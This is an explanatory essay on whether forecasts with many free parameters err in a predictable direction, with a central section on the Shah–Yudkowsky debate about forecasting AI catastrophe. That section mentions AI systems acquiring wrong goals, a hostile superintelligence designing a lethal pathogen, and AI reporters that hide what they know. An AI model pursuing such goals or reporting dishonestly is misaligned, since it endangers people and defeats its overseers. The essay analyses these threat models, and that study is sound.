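# Do Forecasts with More Free Parameters Err in a Predictable Direction?

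## Free parameters, and what it means for an error to have a direction

In statistics and forecasting, a free parameter is anything in a model that neither the data nor the argument fixes, so the forecaster has to choose it. Models with many free parameters have a poor reputation because a determined user can get almost any answer out of them. Whether their errors also tend in one direction is a separate question, and answering it draws on statistics, decision theory and the psychology of judgement.

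Suppose two engineers, Ruiz and Lund, each estimate the chance that a dam fails within fifty years, and the true chance is 1%. Ruiz uses two inputs, the failure rate of similar dams and an adjustment for this dam's age. Lund uses twenty, including the heaviest likely rainfall, the state of the concrete, the chance that a spillway gate jams and the time the operators would need to notice a problem. Lund has ten times as many places to make a mistake. Is there any reason, before seeing her estimate, to expect it to be below 1% rather than above?

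If estimates like Lund's usually come out too low, a reader who knows this can raise them. The reader can only put less weight on them if their errors have no predictable direction.

The best-known complaint about free parameters is only that they make a model unreliable. In 1953 the physicist Enrico Fermi criticised a model of Freeman Dyson's by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann: "With four parameters I can fit an elephant". Von Neumann had added that with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) explains the remark as meaning that adding parameters until a model fits does not give the model physical significance. The remark gave Dyson no way to tell whether his next prediction would be too high or too low.

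### Four things called free parameters

The term covers four different things, and Lund's work on the dam has an example of each:

- coefficients fitted to data: she relates past failures to the height and age of the dams, and the old records set the two slopes, though only roughly;
- probabilities supplied by judgement: she writes down 5% for a jammed gate because an experienced colleague thinks that about right;
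- details of a scenario left unspecified: she assumes that the operators will lower the reservoir in time, without working out who gives the order or how fast the water can leave;
- analyst's choices: she decides whether a partial breach counts as a failure, and whether dams under fifteen metres belong in the data.

These differ in what constrains them. More records narrow the range of slopes that Lund can reasonably report. No comparable record exists for the jammed gate, so her 5% is only as good as her colleague's knowledge. For the reservoir, she has imagined a successful rescue without estimating any value, and that rescue may include a step the pipes cannot perform. A competent colleague could make the opposite decision about partial breaches without making a mistake.

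Social scientists call that last kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom". *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) traces the phrase to a paper by Simmons and colleagues, who used it for the way results vary with the decisions that researchers make. The variation can be large. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, and 57% did so within a margin four times as wide. More of them, 74%, reached the same conclusion as the original study, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite effect. These percentages measure agreement with published results, which may themselves be wrong. They cannot show whether the analysts erred upwards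 or downwards, because nobody knows the true effects.

"Degrees of freedom" here means the number of free parameters in a model. In statistics the phrase also refers to a property of the distribution used in a t-test, and *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) distinguishes the two senses. Free parameters can be hard to count. An analyst who fixes five predictors in advance uses five degrees of freedom, but one who searches a long list for the best five uses more than five, although the finished equations look alike. Piantadosi, whose argument the elephant paper reports, constructed a function that can draw any shape with a single parameter. Statisticians have a measure of *effective* degrees of freedom for such cases, but *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) shows that for some fitting procedures it corresponds very poorly to the model's complexity. So "twenty inputs against two" is shorthand for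 saying that Lund has more flexibility, and the number of inputs is a rough guide to how much more.

### Signed error, bias and variance

A signed error is the estimate minus the truth. If Lund says 3% and the truth is 1%, her signed error is +2 percentage points; if she says 0.2%, it is −0.8. Many measures of accuracy square the error or take its absolute value, which removes the sign that shows whether the estimate was too high or too low.

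One signed error is an event. A lean is a property of a procedure, and to find it one has to imagine running the procedure many times and averaging. The statistical bias of a procedure is its average signed error:

bias = (average estimate) − truth

Its variance is the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average, whether or not that average is anywhere near the truth. The two combine in a simple way. Each error splits into the distance from the estimate to the average estimate, plus the distance from the average estimate to the truth. Square that sum and average it over many runs, and the cross term vanishes, because distances from an average cancel out. What remains is

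mean squared error = bias² + variance

A dartboard example shows how independent the two parts are. Three players throw five darts each, and the table gives each dart's horizontal distance from the centre in centimetres, with negative numbers for darts that land to the left.

| Player | Landing points | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
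| Bo | −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cy | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 2 | 18 |

Bo scatters his darts five times as widely as Ana, but his errors have no direction. Someone betting on his next throw should expect it to land far from the centre but has no reason to prefer the right side to the left. Cy throws as tightly as Ana, but every dart lands to the right. He could remove this bias by aiming four centimetres further left, while a change of aim would not help Bo. Twenty inputs may well make Lund's estimates scatter widely, as Bo's darts do. Anyone who claims that her estimate will be too low has to show that it is also biased downward, as Cy's throws are biased to the right.

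Forecasters use the same split. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a study of how to combine many people's forecasts, divides a forecast's deviation from the truth into bias and noise. It proposes removing any bias first, then combining the unbiased forecasts to reduce the noise. Bias and noise can also move in opposite directions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models trained to forecast under several reward rules. It estimates that in two of the variants, training reduced the bias and added useful information but also made the forecasts noisier, which offset some of the gain.

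A single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was too high or too low. If the dam stands, forecasts of a 0.2% and a 3% chance of failure both look fine. Detecting a bias requires comparing forecasts from many separate occasions with how often the events happened, and having many forecasters on one occasion is no substitute. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested the popular idea that individual errors fall evenly around the truth and cancel when averaged. It used economists' forecasts from a Federal Reserve database, and for 85% of the collective predictions, the test indicated that unbiased forecasters were unlikely to have produced them. This is good evidence that economists err in the same direction as each other on a given occasion, but weaker evidence that they consistently err in one direction over time. An unexpected recession would push every forecast for that quarter to the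 same side of the truth, and an unexpected boom would push the next set to the other side.

### Where a lean can come from

Some leans come from the arithmetic, so they appear even when a computer makes the estimate and nobody prefers a particular answer. Suppose an inspector tests five of a dam's many gates to estimate what share are faulty, and the true share is 30%. The obvious estimate is the number of faulty gates divided by five. Over many repetitions it averages exactly 30%, with a mean squared error of 0.042. A common alternative starts by assuming that every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely and then updates on the sample, which means adding one to the number of faulty gates and dividing by seven. This estimate averages 35.7%, a bias of +5.7 points, but its mean squared error is only about 0.025 because it varies much less from sample to sample. *What Does It Mean to be Biased*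 (Hahn and Harris, 2014) compares the two methods for samples of five, ten and twenty, and finds the biased one more accurate for most true shares, though not all. Its estimates lean towards one half, so on average they are too high when the true share is 30% and too low when it is 70%.

Systematic mistakes in people's reasoning also push their forecasts in particular directions. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between a person's answer and the one a formal rule gives. One of its examples is availability bias, in which people overstate the probability of an event that comes easily to mind. An engineer who has just watched film of a collapsing dam will tend to overestimate the risk that a proposed dam will fail, whether or not she wants it built.

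The direction of a cognitive bias can depend on which cases a researcher studies. People give too little weight to base rates, meaning how common a thing is in general, so they overestimate the probability of rare things and underestimate that of common ones. Hahn and Harris point out that a researcher who studied only rare events would wrongly decide that people jump to conclusions, while one who studied only common events would wrongly decide, from the same habit, that people are too hesitant. They therefore accept that a harmful bias exists only if the error persists on average across a broad range of cases and makes judgments less accurate. They think that most research on bias fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

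Motivated bias is a tendency to settle open choices in favour of a conclusion one prefers. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt give the example of a contractor who underestimates the cost of a project to make a bid more competitive. The contractor may know he is doing this, but the bias need not be conscious. They also count the habit of underestimating how long software will take to write as motivational, although it appears even when nobody gains by misstating the time. It is hard to infer a motive from such an error. A programmer who promises too early a date may want to finish early, or she may have forgotten about testing.

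Researchers disagree about how common motivated bias is. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call it pervasive in decision and risk analysis. Hahn and Harris reviewed decades of experiments on whether people think an outcome is more likely because they want it. They report that well-controlled laboratory studies have mostly failed to find the effect, and that in some, people gave higher probabilities to outcomes they did *not* want. They also note that people tend to rate their own risk of a rare misfortune as lower than other people's, which looks like wishful thinking, but their own risk of a common misfortune as higher, which wishful thinking does not explain. A contractor with money at stake is in a different position from a laboratory volunteer, so these experiments don't show that his forecasts are unbiased. But given their results, a critic who alleges motivated bias in a particular forecaster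 needs evidence about that forecaster.

In everyday English "bias" suggests unfairness, which causes confusion in arguments about forecasts. A statistical bias in Lund's method means that its forecasts are too high or too low on average. Pointing out this bias doesn't accuse Lund of unfairness, so she can't rebut it by showing that she has no stake in the dam.

### Log-odds, and the meaning of "optimistic"

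Percentages are a poor scale for errors about rare events. If the true chance is 1%, an estimate can be at most one point too low but as much as 99 points too high. Forecasters often use log-odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0, at 10% they are 1 to 9 and −2.20, and at 1% they are 1 to 99 and −4.60. On this scale, going from 10% to 1% is a slightly longer step than going from 50% to 10%, although it covers nine percentage points rather than forty.

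On the log-odds scale, probabilities of 0 and 1 become negative and positive infinity. This can be inconvenient in practice. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), for example, had to replace forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 before analysing them.

Whether errors lean in one direction on average also depends on the scale. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated forecasting tournaments in which skilled forecasters missed the true probability by up to half a bit either way and unskilled ones by up to two bits. If a bit means a doubling or halving of the odds, the unskilled forecasters' errors are more scattered but, by construction, have no lean in log-odds. When the true probability is 10%, the two extremes of the unskilled range are 30.8% (the odds multiplied by four) and 2.7% (the odds divided by four). In log-odds, these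 errors are +1.39 and −1.39, which cancel. In percentage points, they are +20.8 and −7.3, which average +6.7. Each forecaster errs in the same direction on both scales, but the average error is zero on one and positive on the other, so a claim that estimates lean should specify the scale used for averaging.

A claim that errors have a direction also has to define each direction. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a debate between the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an "optimistic" error is one that puts the probability of catastrophe too low. The word describes the estimate rather than the forecaster's temperament. If Lund reports 0.2% for a dam whose true chance of failure is 1%, her estimate is optimistic by 0.8 percentage points, or by 1.6 in log-odds, even if she generally expects dams to fail.

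## The argument that loosely specified models make AI look too safe

In a November 2021 chat, Shah and Yudkowsky debated whether advanced AI would destroy humanity. Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly would. Shah took the danger seriously but could not see what justified such confidence. Yudkowsky gave a general reason for distrusting hopeful forecasts. He said that any consistent story about the mechanisms inside an AI system gives a less optimistic forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata", by which he meant listing the properties one would like a system to have and assuming it can have them all.

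The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the log early in 2022. That March, readers questioned the participants in an online thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The commenter Vaniver defended Yudkowsky's principle and told Shah that his model might have too many free parameters. Shah answered that no one can predict the direction of his errors from the extra free parameters alone.

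### How a vague description can hide a conflict

Yudkowsky's example is "an AGI that just helps humans instead of replacing them". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the kinds of thinking people do. Suppose an optimist, asked how powerful this helper would be, pictures it handing over complete recipes for molecular factories and answers that it could change the fate of the world. Asked how safe it would be, the optimist pictures it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof and answers that it would be very safe. Each answer fits the system the optimist is picturing, but the two systems are different. "Helps humans" describes both, so the optimist can switch between them without noticing.

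Adding details makes the conflict clear. If the helper sends megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators that place trillions of atoms, it is clearly powerful, but no human could check what all those instructions do.

Lund could make the same mistake with her dam. Her estimate assumes that the operators lower the reservoir in time. She might picture a wide outlet when she asks whether the water can leave fast enough, and a narrow one when she asks whether the town below will stay dry. If every outlet wide enough to save the dam would flood the town, she won't discover this until she writes down a width.

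Yudkowsky compared hopeful AI researchers to alchemists who want a single metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals itself like flesh. An alchemist who knows nothing about the structure of metals has no reason to think this combination is difficult to make. Yudkowsky granted that somebody might one day make a material with several of these properties, but only by understanding what produces them, which takes time.

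He also believed he had seen the pattern in practice, because he thought MIRI was the only group giving concrete examples and by far the most pessimistic one. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single group, described by one of its own members, and because people who already expect a disaster have their own reasons to work out in detail how it would happen.

### The argument in four steps

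Nobody in the exchange laid the reasoning out formally. Put together from Yudkowsky's remarks and Vaniver's defence of them, it runs:

1. An abstract description of a future AI system leaves many parameters free.
2. A forecaster can therefore assume several good properties together that no real system could combine.
3. Filling in the details can only remove possibilities.
4. So forecasts made from abstract descriptions lean optimistic.

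Vaniver suggested a small change, from calling a detailed story "less optimistic" than a loose one to calling it "no more optimistic", because the details sometimes reveal no conflict and leave the forecast unchanged. For a forecaster who doesn't yet know whether there is a conflict, though, the expected correction is still downward. Suppose a loosely described safety plan looks 90% likely to work, but there is a 30% chance that its parts conflict and it cannot work at all. If the forecaster didn't allow for hidden conflicts when estimating the 90%, the plan's chance of working is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. If the forecaster already allowed for them, no further correction is needed.

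Yudkowsky and Vaniver accept all four steps. Shah agrees that abstract descriptions leave parameters free, and says this is true of everyone's forecasts because no human can imagine the future in full detail. He also agrees that people sometimes combine incompatible hopes, but denies that this explains his own views. He does not dispute that details rule out possibilities, but he rejects the conclusion that abstract forecasts lean optimistic, which he thinks needs a further assumption about the forecaster.

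It does need something more, because details rule out bad possibilities as well as good ones. Lund might fear a storm that arrives without warning and also rains for weeks until the reservoir overflows. Weeks of rain would be a warning, so this disaster is as incoherent as the rescue with an outlet both wide and narrow. Suppose she starts with ten equally likely scenarios, and the dam survives in five of them. If working out the details eliminates three survivals and one failure, the chance of survival drops from 50% to 33%, but if it eliminates one survival and three failures, the chance rises to 67%.

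For the mathematical part of the case, Vaniver argued that removing constraints cannot shrink a space of candidate solutions, so it cannot make the space less likely to contain one that works. That is correct, and the same reasoning applies to candidate disasters. Someone who asks whether there is any way for a project to go wrong, and leaves the constraints loose, will count some ways that could never happen.

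Shah had complained in the dialogue that stories of doom also lacked detail. He could accept that a hostile superintelligence might design a pathogen that kills everyone, but he could not find a concrete account of how people had built it and why its goals had come out so wrong. Yudkowsky offered as much detail as Shah liked, and suggested imagining a much larger version of MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, trained on video games, text, puzzles and robot tasks. A week later Shah asked which wrong goal this system would pursue. Yudkowsky replied that one could hardly guess this in advance, just as one could not have worked out what a human would be like from the fact that evolution rewards reproduction. He offered to invent "weird false specifics". Shah agreed that the lack of a good concrete story did not mean that people were safe.

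So both men were willing to leave an important parameter of the disaster unspecified. Yudkowsky can defend this if nearly every goal the system might acquire would lead to catastrophe, because the specific goal would then hardly matter. But that is a claim about AI systems, and it needs its own evidence. Shah listed it among the arguments for doom that he understood but did not endorse. If it is true, it explains why vague optimistic forecasts about AI are worse than vague pessimistic ones, but nobody could find out whether it is true by counting the free parameters in Shah's model.

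### Which way is the forecaster leaning?

In the thread, Shah illustrated his objection with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. If Alice uses a model with more free parameters, a critic has to "posit a bias" before predicting the direction of her mistakes. If she leans towards optimism, for example, she will use the extra parameters to be more optimistic. Shah knew that Yudkowsky suspected him of this bias, and he disagreed.

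Vaniver answered by adding a second forecaster, Pessimistic Bob. Fewer constraints make it easier for Alice to imagine a solution and for Bob to imagine that none exists. Vaniver accepted this as a description of how people think but not as mathematics, because removing constraints cannot eliminate a solution. Bob goes wrong by overlooking most of the space or by searching obviously hopeless parts of it. This answer works if the forecast concerns whether a solution exists. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on whether anyone finds the solution in time and uses it, and extra freedom in those parts of the model lets Bob assume that no one will.

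Vaniver then suggested that the missing bias is optimism. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all humans are optimistic by default, so it is reasonable to suspect anyone of optimism without clear evidence to the contrary. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky had cited old experiments in which people's "expected case" for a plan was indistinguishable from their best case, and the real outcome was usually worse than their worst case. These findings would be a reason to expect forecasts to err toward safety in particular. But relying on them would also concede Shah's point about the argument's structure, since people's optimism would bias the forecasts and the free parameters would only allow it to. People planning their own projects may also differ from people estimating the danger from someone else's technology.

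Pessimists can be accused of bias too. Shah mentioned what he called an uncharitable reading of Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, on which they had a "Murphy bias" and assumed that the worst would happen unless there was an ironclad argument for safety. He did not claim that this was true, but raised it to show what puzzled him. He could usually agree that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving some problem, but not that failure to solve it meant near-certain death.

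In his reply, Yudkowsky proposed a source of error that does not depend on anyone's wishes. He said that when engineers are wrong about a rocket, they never find that the steel was stronger than they thought and the rocket came back with fewer scratches than expected. The strains and temperatures in a rocket are large compared with what its materials can bear, so it will explode unless the engineers get every part of the design right. Ignorance makes them less able to produce the one outcome they want. Engineers who rely on a first, simple model of the rocket are therefore more likely to get unpleasant surprises than pleasant ones.

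This is a better argument than the one from vagueness, because it explains why errors would fall on one side. It applies to any project in which few arrangements work and many fail. Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether building a safe AI system is such a project. Soares noted that the other side would likely answer that many things do work out easily and people stop noticing them, while the difficult ones keep attracting attention. That would lead people to overestimate how often projects fail.

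Yudkowsky added that a good forecaster corrects for the asymmetry by becoming pessimistic enough that good and bad surprises are equally likely again. An outsider who lowers the corrected forecast further for "optimism" will be correcting the same error twice.

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether someone has the bias. Vaniver had mixed feelings about Yudkowsky's habit of matching what someone says to a familiar pattern and replying to the pattern, which isn't always what the speaker thinks. Another commenter, Raemon, remembered a critic who kept accusing him of one particular bias. Raemon examined his own reasoning and found good arguments, while the critic watched his behaviour and found the bias. Raemon eventually decided that both of them had been right. If so, Shah's confidence in his own motives doesn't show that he is free of the bias, and a critic who detects it hasn't refuted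 his reasons.

### How much could one free parameter matter?

Shah also objected that the principle is too weak. A forecaster who combined every hopeful property at will would conclude that the chance of catastrophe was about zero. If the truth is no more optimistic than that, we learn only that "p(doom) >= ~0%", which nobody disputed. Shah's own estimate was already far above zero in terms of odds, and the principle gives no reason to raise it to the near-certainty that Yudkowsky believed in.

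Vaniver replied that a forecaster needn't be that reckless to make a large error. A single extra free parameter can let someone believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true chance is 100%. In Lund's case, the free parameter is the width of the outlet. She may be nearly sure, and right, that engineers can make an outlet wide enough to drain the reservoir and that they can make one narrow enough to spare the town. But if she never settles on one width, she can put the chance of failure at 5% even when no single width would do both and the rescue is impossible. Her estimate would look moderate, so she couldn't detect the mistake from the number alone.

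Vaniver had made this mistake about voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two; and no single voter may dictate the result. Vaniver at first did not believe the theorem, because each condition seemed easy to satisfy and a rule that satisfied them all was easy to imagine. Vaniver came to believe it after trying, in response to someone else's comment, to write out the whole rule and finding that this was impossible.

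A second example came from work on getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. A colleague suggested to Vaniver that a method of initializing neural networks so that they contained only honest reporters might nearly solve the problem. Vaniver wondered whether such a method could exist, since any set of parts that could make an honest reporter might also be enough to make a dishonest one. Nobody has proved that the properties conflict in this case, and Vaniver began to suspect that they do only when he asked what the parts would be.

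The Arrow story shows that an intelligent person can sincerely imagine something impossible. It can't show how often the properties people want from AI systems conflict, and Vaniver said that people should base their expectations on many examples rather than one chosen counterexample. Vaniver also cited plans for growing meat in factories that seem to need equipment both larger and smaller than today's. Shah cited an AI system that mastered the video game Dota, although experts had thought it very unlikely that a system would have all of the many abilities it needed.

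Shah agreed that, all else equal, one should prefer the model with fewer free parameters, but he believed his own model matched reality better than Yudkowsky's did.

### Reasoning from what training selects for

Shah also denied that he was freely combining desirable properties. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviours over others, which in effect selects among the many systems that training could produce. Shah tries to predict a system's properties from what its training selected for, so he cannot assume a property just because it would make the system safe. In the dialogue, for instance, he suggested that an advanced system would already understand human concepts from its earlier training, so that when people rewarded it for good behaviour, training might well connect its goals to the right concepts. He did not regard this as his main reason for hope.

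Yudkowsky preferred to ask what algorithm could produce the behaviour, and what else that algorithm would do. Shah thought the whole disagreement might be about which kind of argument people should trust more, given how little they now know. He said arguments about mechanisms would deserve more trust if people had perfect knowledge. Vaniver objected that an argument about selection must either translate into a claim about mechanisms or still be able to mislead in exactly the way Yudkowsky described. Shah accepted this "in some platonic sense", because if his conclusion is true then some mechanism makes it true, but he may have good evidence for the conclusion before anyone can describe the mechanism.

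Yudkowsky's strongest evidence against the method is human evolution. Natural selection favored leaving descendants, yet it produced people who build Moon rockets without much thought for how many descendants they will have. Anyone who had predicted human goals from what evolution selected for would have been badly wrong. If training shapes AI systems in the same way, Shah's method will make them look more faithful to their training than they are, and his forecasts will be too optimistic, even if his model has no free parameters.

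### The request for one concrete example

Soares described the danger more narrowly than Yudkowsky had. He said that people often keep track of many possible futures by their general properties, as one might sort numbers into even and odd. They then forget which properties can't occur together. His remedy was to regularly produce at least one fully concrete case that has all the claimed properties at once. He said that almost nobody visibly tries to do this for hopeful AI scenarios, and he asked Shah to describe a hopeful world to Yudkowsky in full detail.

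In the same thread, Soares asked Shah and two other researchers for a detailed story in which things go well. The individual details did not have to be plausible. Shah linked to a document he had written a couple of years before, which mostly covered the period before any system could kill everyone. A reader objected that tools for inspecting an AI system might reveal that it was planning to kill people but give no one a way to change it, so the story still needed a miracle at the crucial point. Shah agreed that the document did not deal with this.

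Shah had been more specific in the dialogue. When Yudkowsky asked how a safely limited AI could help with safety research, Shah described assistants that would label the parts of a neural network in words people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky distinguished these from a superhuman adviser, which he thought would be powerful but lethal, and from help with reading the literature, which he thought would be harmless but useless. Shah said he had meant the labelling and searching all along. Yudkowsky thought such tools would not be enough, while Shah still thought they would help significantly. Shah remarked that their continued disagreement after clearing up the ambiguity was revealing.

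Being concrete can also distort a forecast. In another proposal, two copies of an AI system debate a question and a human judge rewards the better answer. When pressed for detail about it, Shah described a version simple enough to program. He called this version "stupidly inefficient" and agreed that it could not compete with other ways of building AI. He later explained that the demand for detail had led him to describe it instead of the version he would expect in the real world. A forecaster who can specify only the crudest form of an idea will produce a detailed story that is too pessimistic.

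A complete and consistent example would still be useful because it would prove that the hoped-for properties can coexist, though it wouldn't show how probable they are. Failure to produce one is weaker evidence, since Shah thought that simple concrete stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones sound implausible, whether they end in safety or in doom.

### Two toy models

Shah eventually suggested that he and Vaniver had different toy models in mind. In the model he attributed to Vaniver, a forecaster searches possible approaches for one with all the right features. Because the forecaster treats the features as independent, they may think a solution exists when none does, but they never miss one that does exist. In Shah's own model, a forecaster estimates the probability of each fact about the world that a proposed solution depends on, then multiplies the probabilities. Shah thought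 this would not produce a systematic error towards optimism without further assumptions.

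## Splitting an outcome into steps or causes

Vaniver doubted that multiplying separate probabilities was as harmless as Shah thought, and gave an example using whole numbers. Half are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that a number is both, when the true chance is zero. Vaniver could not easily think of an equally simple case in which multiplying gives too low an answer, but Shah gave one. A number has a 50% chance of being even and a 25% chance of being divisible by 4, and these multiply to 12.5%. The true chance that it is both is 25%, because every number divisible by 4 is even.

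The separate probabilities in these examples are correct, and the error comes only from multiplying them. Multiplying gives the right joint probability when the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether one holds would not change the probability of the other. When they are not, a short derivation gives the direction of the error.

### The sign of the error

Give each condition an indicator, a variable that equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The average value of an indicator is the probability of its condition. If you multiply two indicators together, the result is 1 only when both conditions hold, so the average of that product is the joint probability. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For two indicators, this means

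P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = covariance of the indicators of A and B

A forecaster who multiplies estimates P(A and B) as P(A)P(B). The signed error, which is the estimate minus the true probability, is therefore the covariance with its sign reversed. Covariance has the same sign as correlation, so the product is too low when the conditions tend to occur together and too high when they tend to exclude each other. For example, "even" and "odd" have a covariance of −0.25, so the product is 25 percentage points too high. "Even" and "divisible by 4" have a covariance of +0.125, so the product is 12.5 points too low.

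The chance that at least one of two conditions, A and B, holds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so underestimating the joint probability makes the result too high. When conditions tend to occur together, treating them as independent therefore understates the chance that all of them hold and overstates the chance that at least one does.

Multiplying the probabilities of conditions that tend to occur together makes the combined outcome look too unlikely. The error is pessimistic if the outcome is a plan succeeding and optimistic if it is a disaster. When several things go wrong together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives an example from the nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry, Alabama. Its designers meant its five emergency cooling systems to be independent, but the electrical cables that controlled them ran too close together,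 and a single fire damaged all five. Suppose each system had a 1% chance of being out of action. Multiplying gives one chance in ten billion of losing all five. If such a fire had one chance in ten thousand, that answer would be too low by a factor of a million.

Lund's dam has the same weakness. A storm heavy enough to fill the reservoir may also cut power to the gates and block the operators' road. If she multiplies the separate chances of a flood, a gate failure and an absent crew, her estimate of the chance that the dam fails will be too low, even if she isn't biased in the dam's favor.

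### How far off the product can be

Vaniver still suspected a bias after seeing Shah's example. He argued that the joint probability of two conditions can't be higher than the larger of their probabilities but can be lower than the smaller one, so their product is not an unbiased estimate. The upper limit should be the smaller probability, because the less likely condition holds whenever both do.

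The correction looks as if it helps Vaniver, since it leaves even less room for high joint probabilities. But the product is itself below the smaller probability, so what matters is how much room the truth has on either side of the product. The Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, answer this. If the separate probabilities are p and q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

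The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one condition, p + q minus the joint probability, cannot exceed 1.

| p | q | Lowest possible joint probability | Product | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 9% | 10% |

If two conditions each have a 10% probability, the product of their probabilities can be at most one percentage point too high but as much as nine points too low, which is the opposite of what Vaniver's argument requires. The limits are the same for two conditions at 90%. At 50%, the product can be too high by as much as it can be too low. The possible overestimate is larger than the possible underestimate only when one condition is more likely than not and the other is less likely than not.

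The fact that an error can be large doesn't show that it is common. If the two conditions at 10% nearly always excluded each other, the product would nearly always be slightly too high. Shah claimed only that the direction of the error depends on the correlations, so he did not expect to know it in advance. He did not claim that the product is unbiased in the mathematical sense, because that would require a probability distribution over the conditions people multiply, and nobody has one.

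Vaniver's point that extra conditions can never enlarge the set of solutions does not settle the direction of the error either. He acknowledged that some conditions are superfluous, and multiplying by a probability for each condition lowers the estimate even for those. If a number must be divisible by 4, also requiring it to be even rules out no candidates, so halving the probability for that second condition makes the estimate too low.

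Vaniver was mainly interested in whether *any* number is both even and odd, which involves searching through many candidates as well as multiplying. Shah agreed that such a search produces systematic errors, but denied that he was doing one.

### Meat vats and video games

When arithmetic doesn't determine the sign of the correlation, a forecaster has to work it out from knowledge of the subject. Vaniver's example is factory-grown meat, which companies hope to produce by growing animal cells in tanks called bioreactors. According to an analysis he cited, bigger tanks do better on some criteria and smaller tanks on others. Engineers could make progress on each criterion separately, so projections assumed great progress on all of them at once, which would require tanks to be both bigger and smaller than today's.

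When one criterion depends on volume and the other on surface area, a designer can resolve a conflict like this with a material such as a zeolite, whose pores give even a tiny piece an enormous surface area. Vaniver thought that both sets of criteria for the tanks depended on volume, which would rule this out. Shah replied that if Vaniver had described the problem correctly, Shah's own method would reproduce the mistake. The method's forecasts will look optimistic whenever the forecaster doesn't know that two requirements conflict.

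Shah's Dota example was the system OpenAI Five. People thought one algorithm was unlikely to combine abilities such as planning at several levels, working out what is happening in unseen parts of the map, cooperating with teammates, understanding cause and effect, and coping with a huge number of possible moves. As Shah understood it, even OpenAI, the most optimistic party, expected to need a special method for breaking a task into subtasks. A standard learning algorithm turned out to be enough, though its developers added rewards for useful intermediate results and varied the game's conditions during training. Getting all the abilities together was much easier than a separate estimate for each would suggest.

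The meat criteria place conflicting demands on the size of the tank, so satisfying one makes another harder to satisfy. In Dota, one training process produced all the abilities, so evidence that it had produced some was evidence that it could produce the rest. A forecaster who recognises either structure beforehand can predict which way the multiplication will err. But these two cases can't show which structure is more common. Shah chose Dota after he knew the outcome, and the meat example relies on Vaniver's reading of somebody else's analysis.

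Old problems may be more likely to involve conflicting criteria. If a tank that met every criterion were easy to design, someone would probably have built it. A high proportion of the combinations that remain unbuilt after decades of effort will therefore be impossible. This reasoning applies less to a new technology, where people have tried few combinations.

Shah described several ways to reduce the error when the forecaster has time. The forecaster can consider how compatible two factors are, or fill in the details of one scenario, which can show either that its parts fit together or that they conflict. The forecaster can also choose factors that depend less on each other. For example, several estimates about the state of AI research in a given year may all depend on how soon powerful systems arrive. Asking instead what the research will look like a given number of years before those systems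 arrive removes much of the dependence.

### More steps, larger errors

The error from treating conditions as independent can grow quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose a project needs six things to go right and each has a 60% chance. Multiplying gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Now suppose all six depend on whether the project has a competent manager. With a good manager each has a 90% chance, with a bad one each has a 30% chance, and the two kinds of manager are equally likely. Each condition still has a 60% chance overall, so the forecaster's individual estimates are correct. But the chance that all six go right is 53.1% with a good manager and 0.07% with a bad one, which averages to 26.6%.

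| Number of conditions | Product of the separate probabilities | True joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 33.2% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17.4% |

With two conditions, the true probability is 1.25 times the product, and with ten it is nearly thirty times. Arguments with this many steps are common. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, for example, has six premises.

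Six conditions, each with a 60% probability, could also conflict so that they can never all hold. The product of their probabilities would then be 4.7 percentage points too high, whereas it would be about 55 points too low if the conditions always held together. In log-odds, the error from conflict is larger. It is infinite, because a true probability of zero corresponds to minus infinity. A forecaster who cares about the difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" therefore has as much reason to look for conflicts as for shared causes.

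Conditional probabilities avoid the problem. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B holds in the cases in which A does. For any three conditions,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

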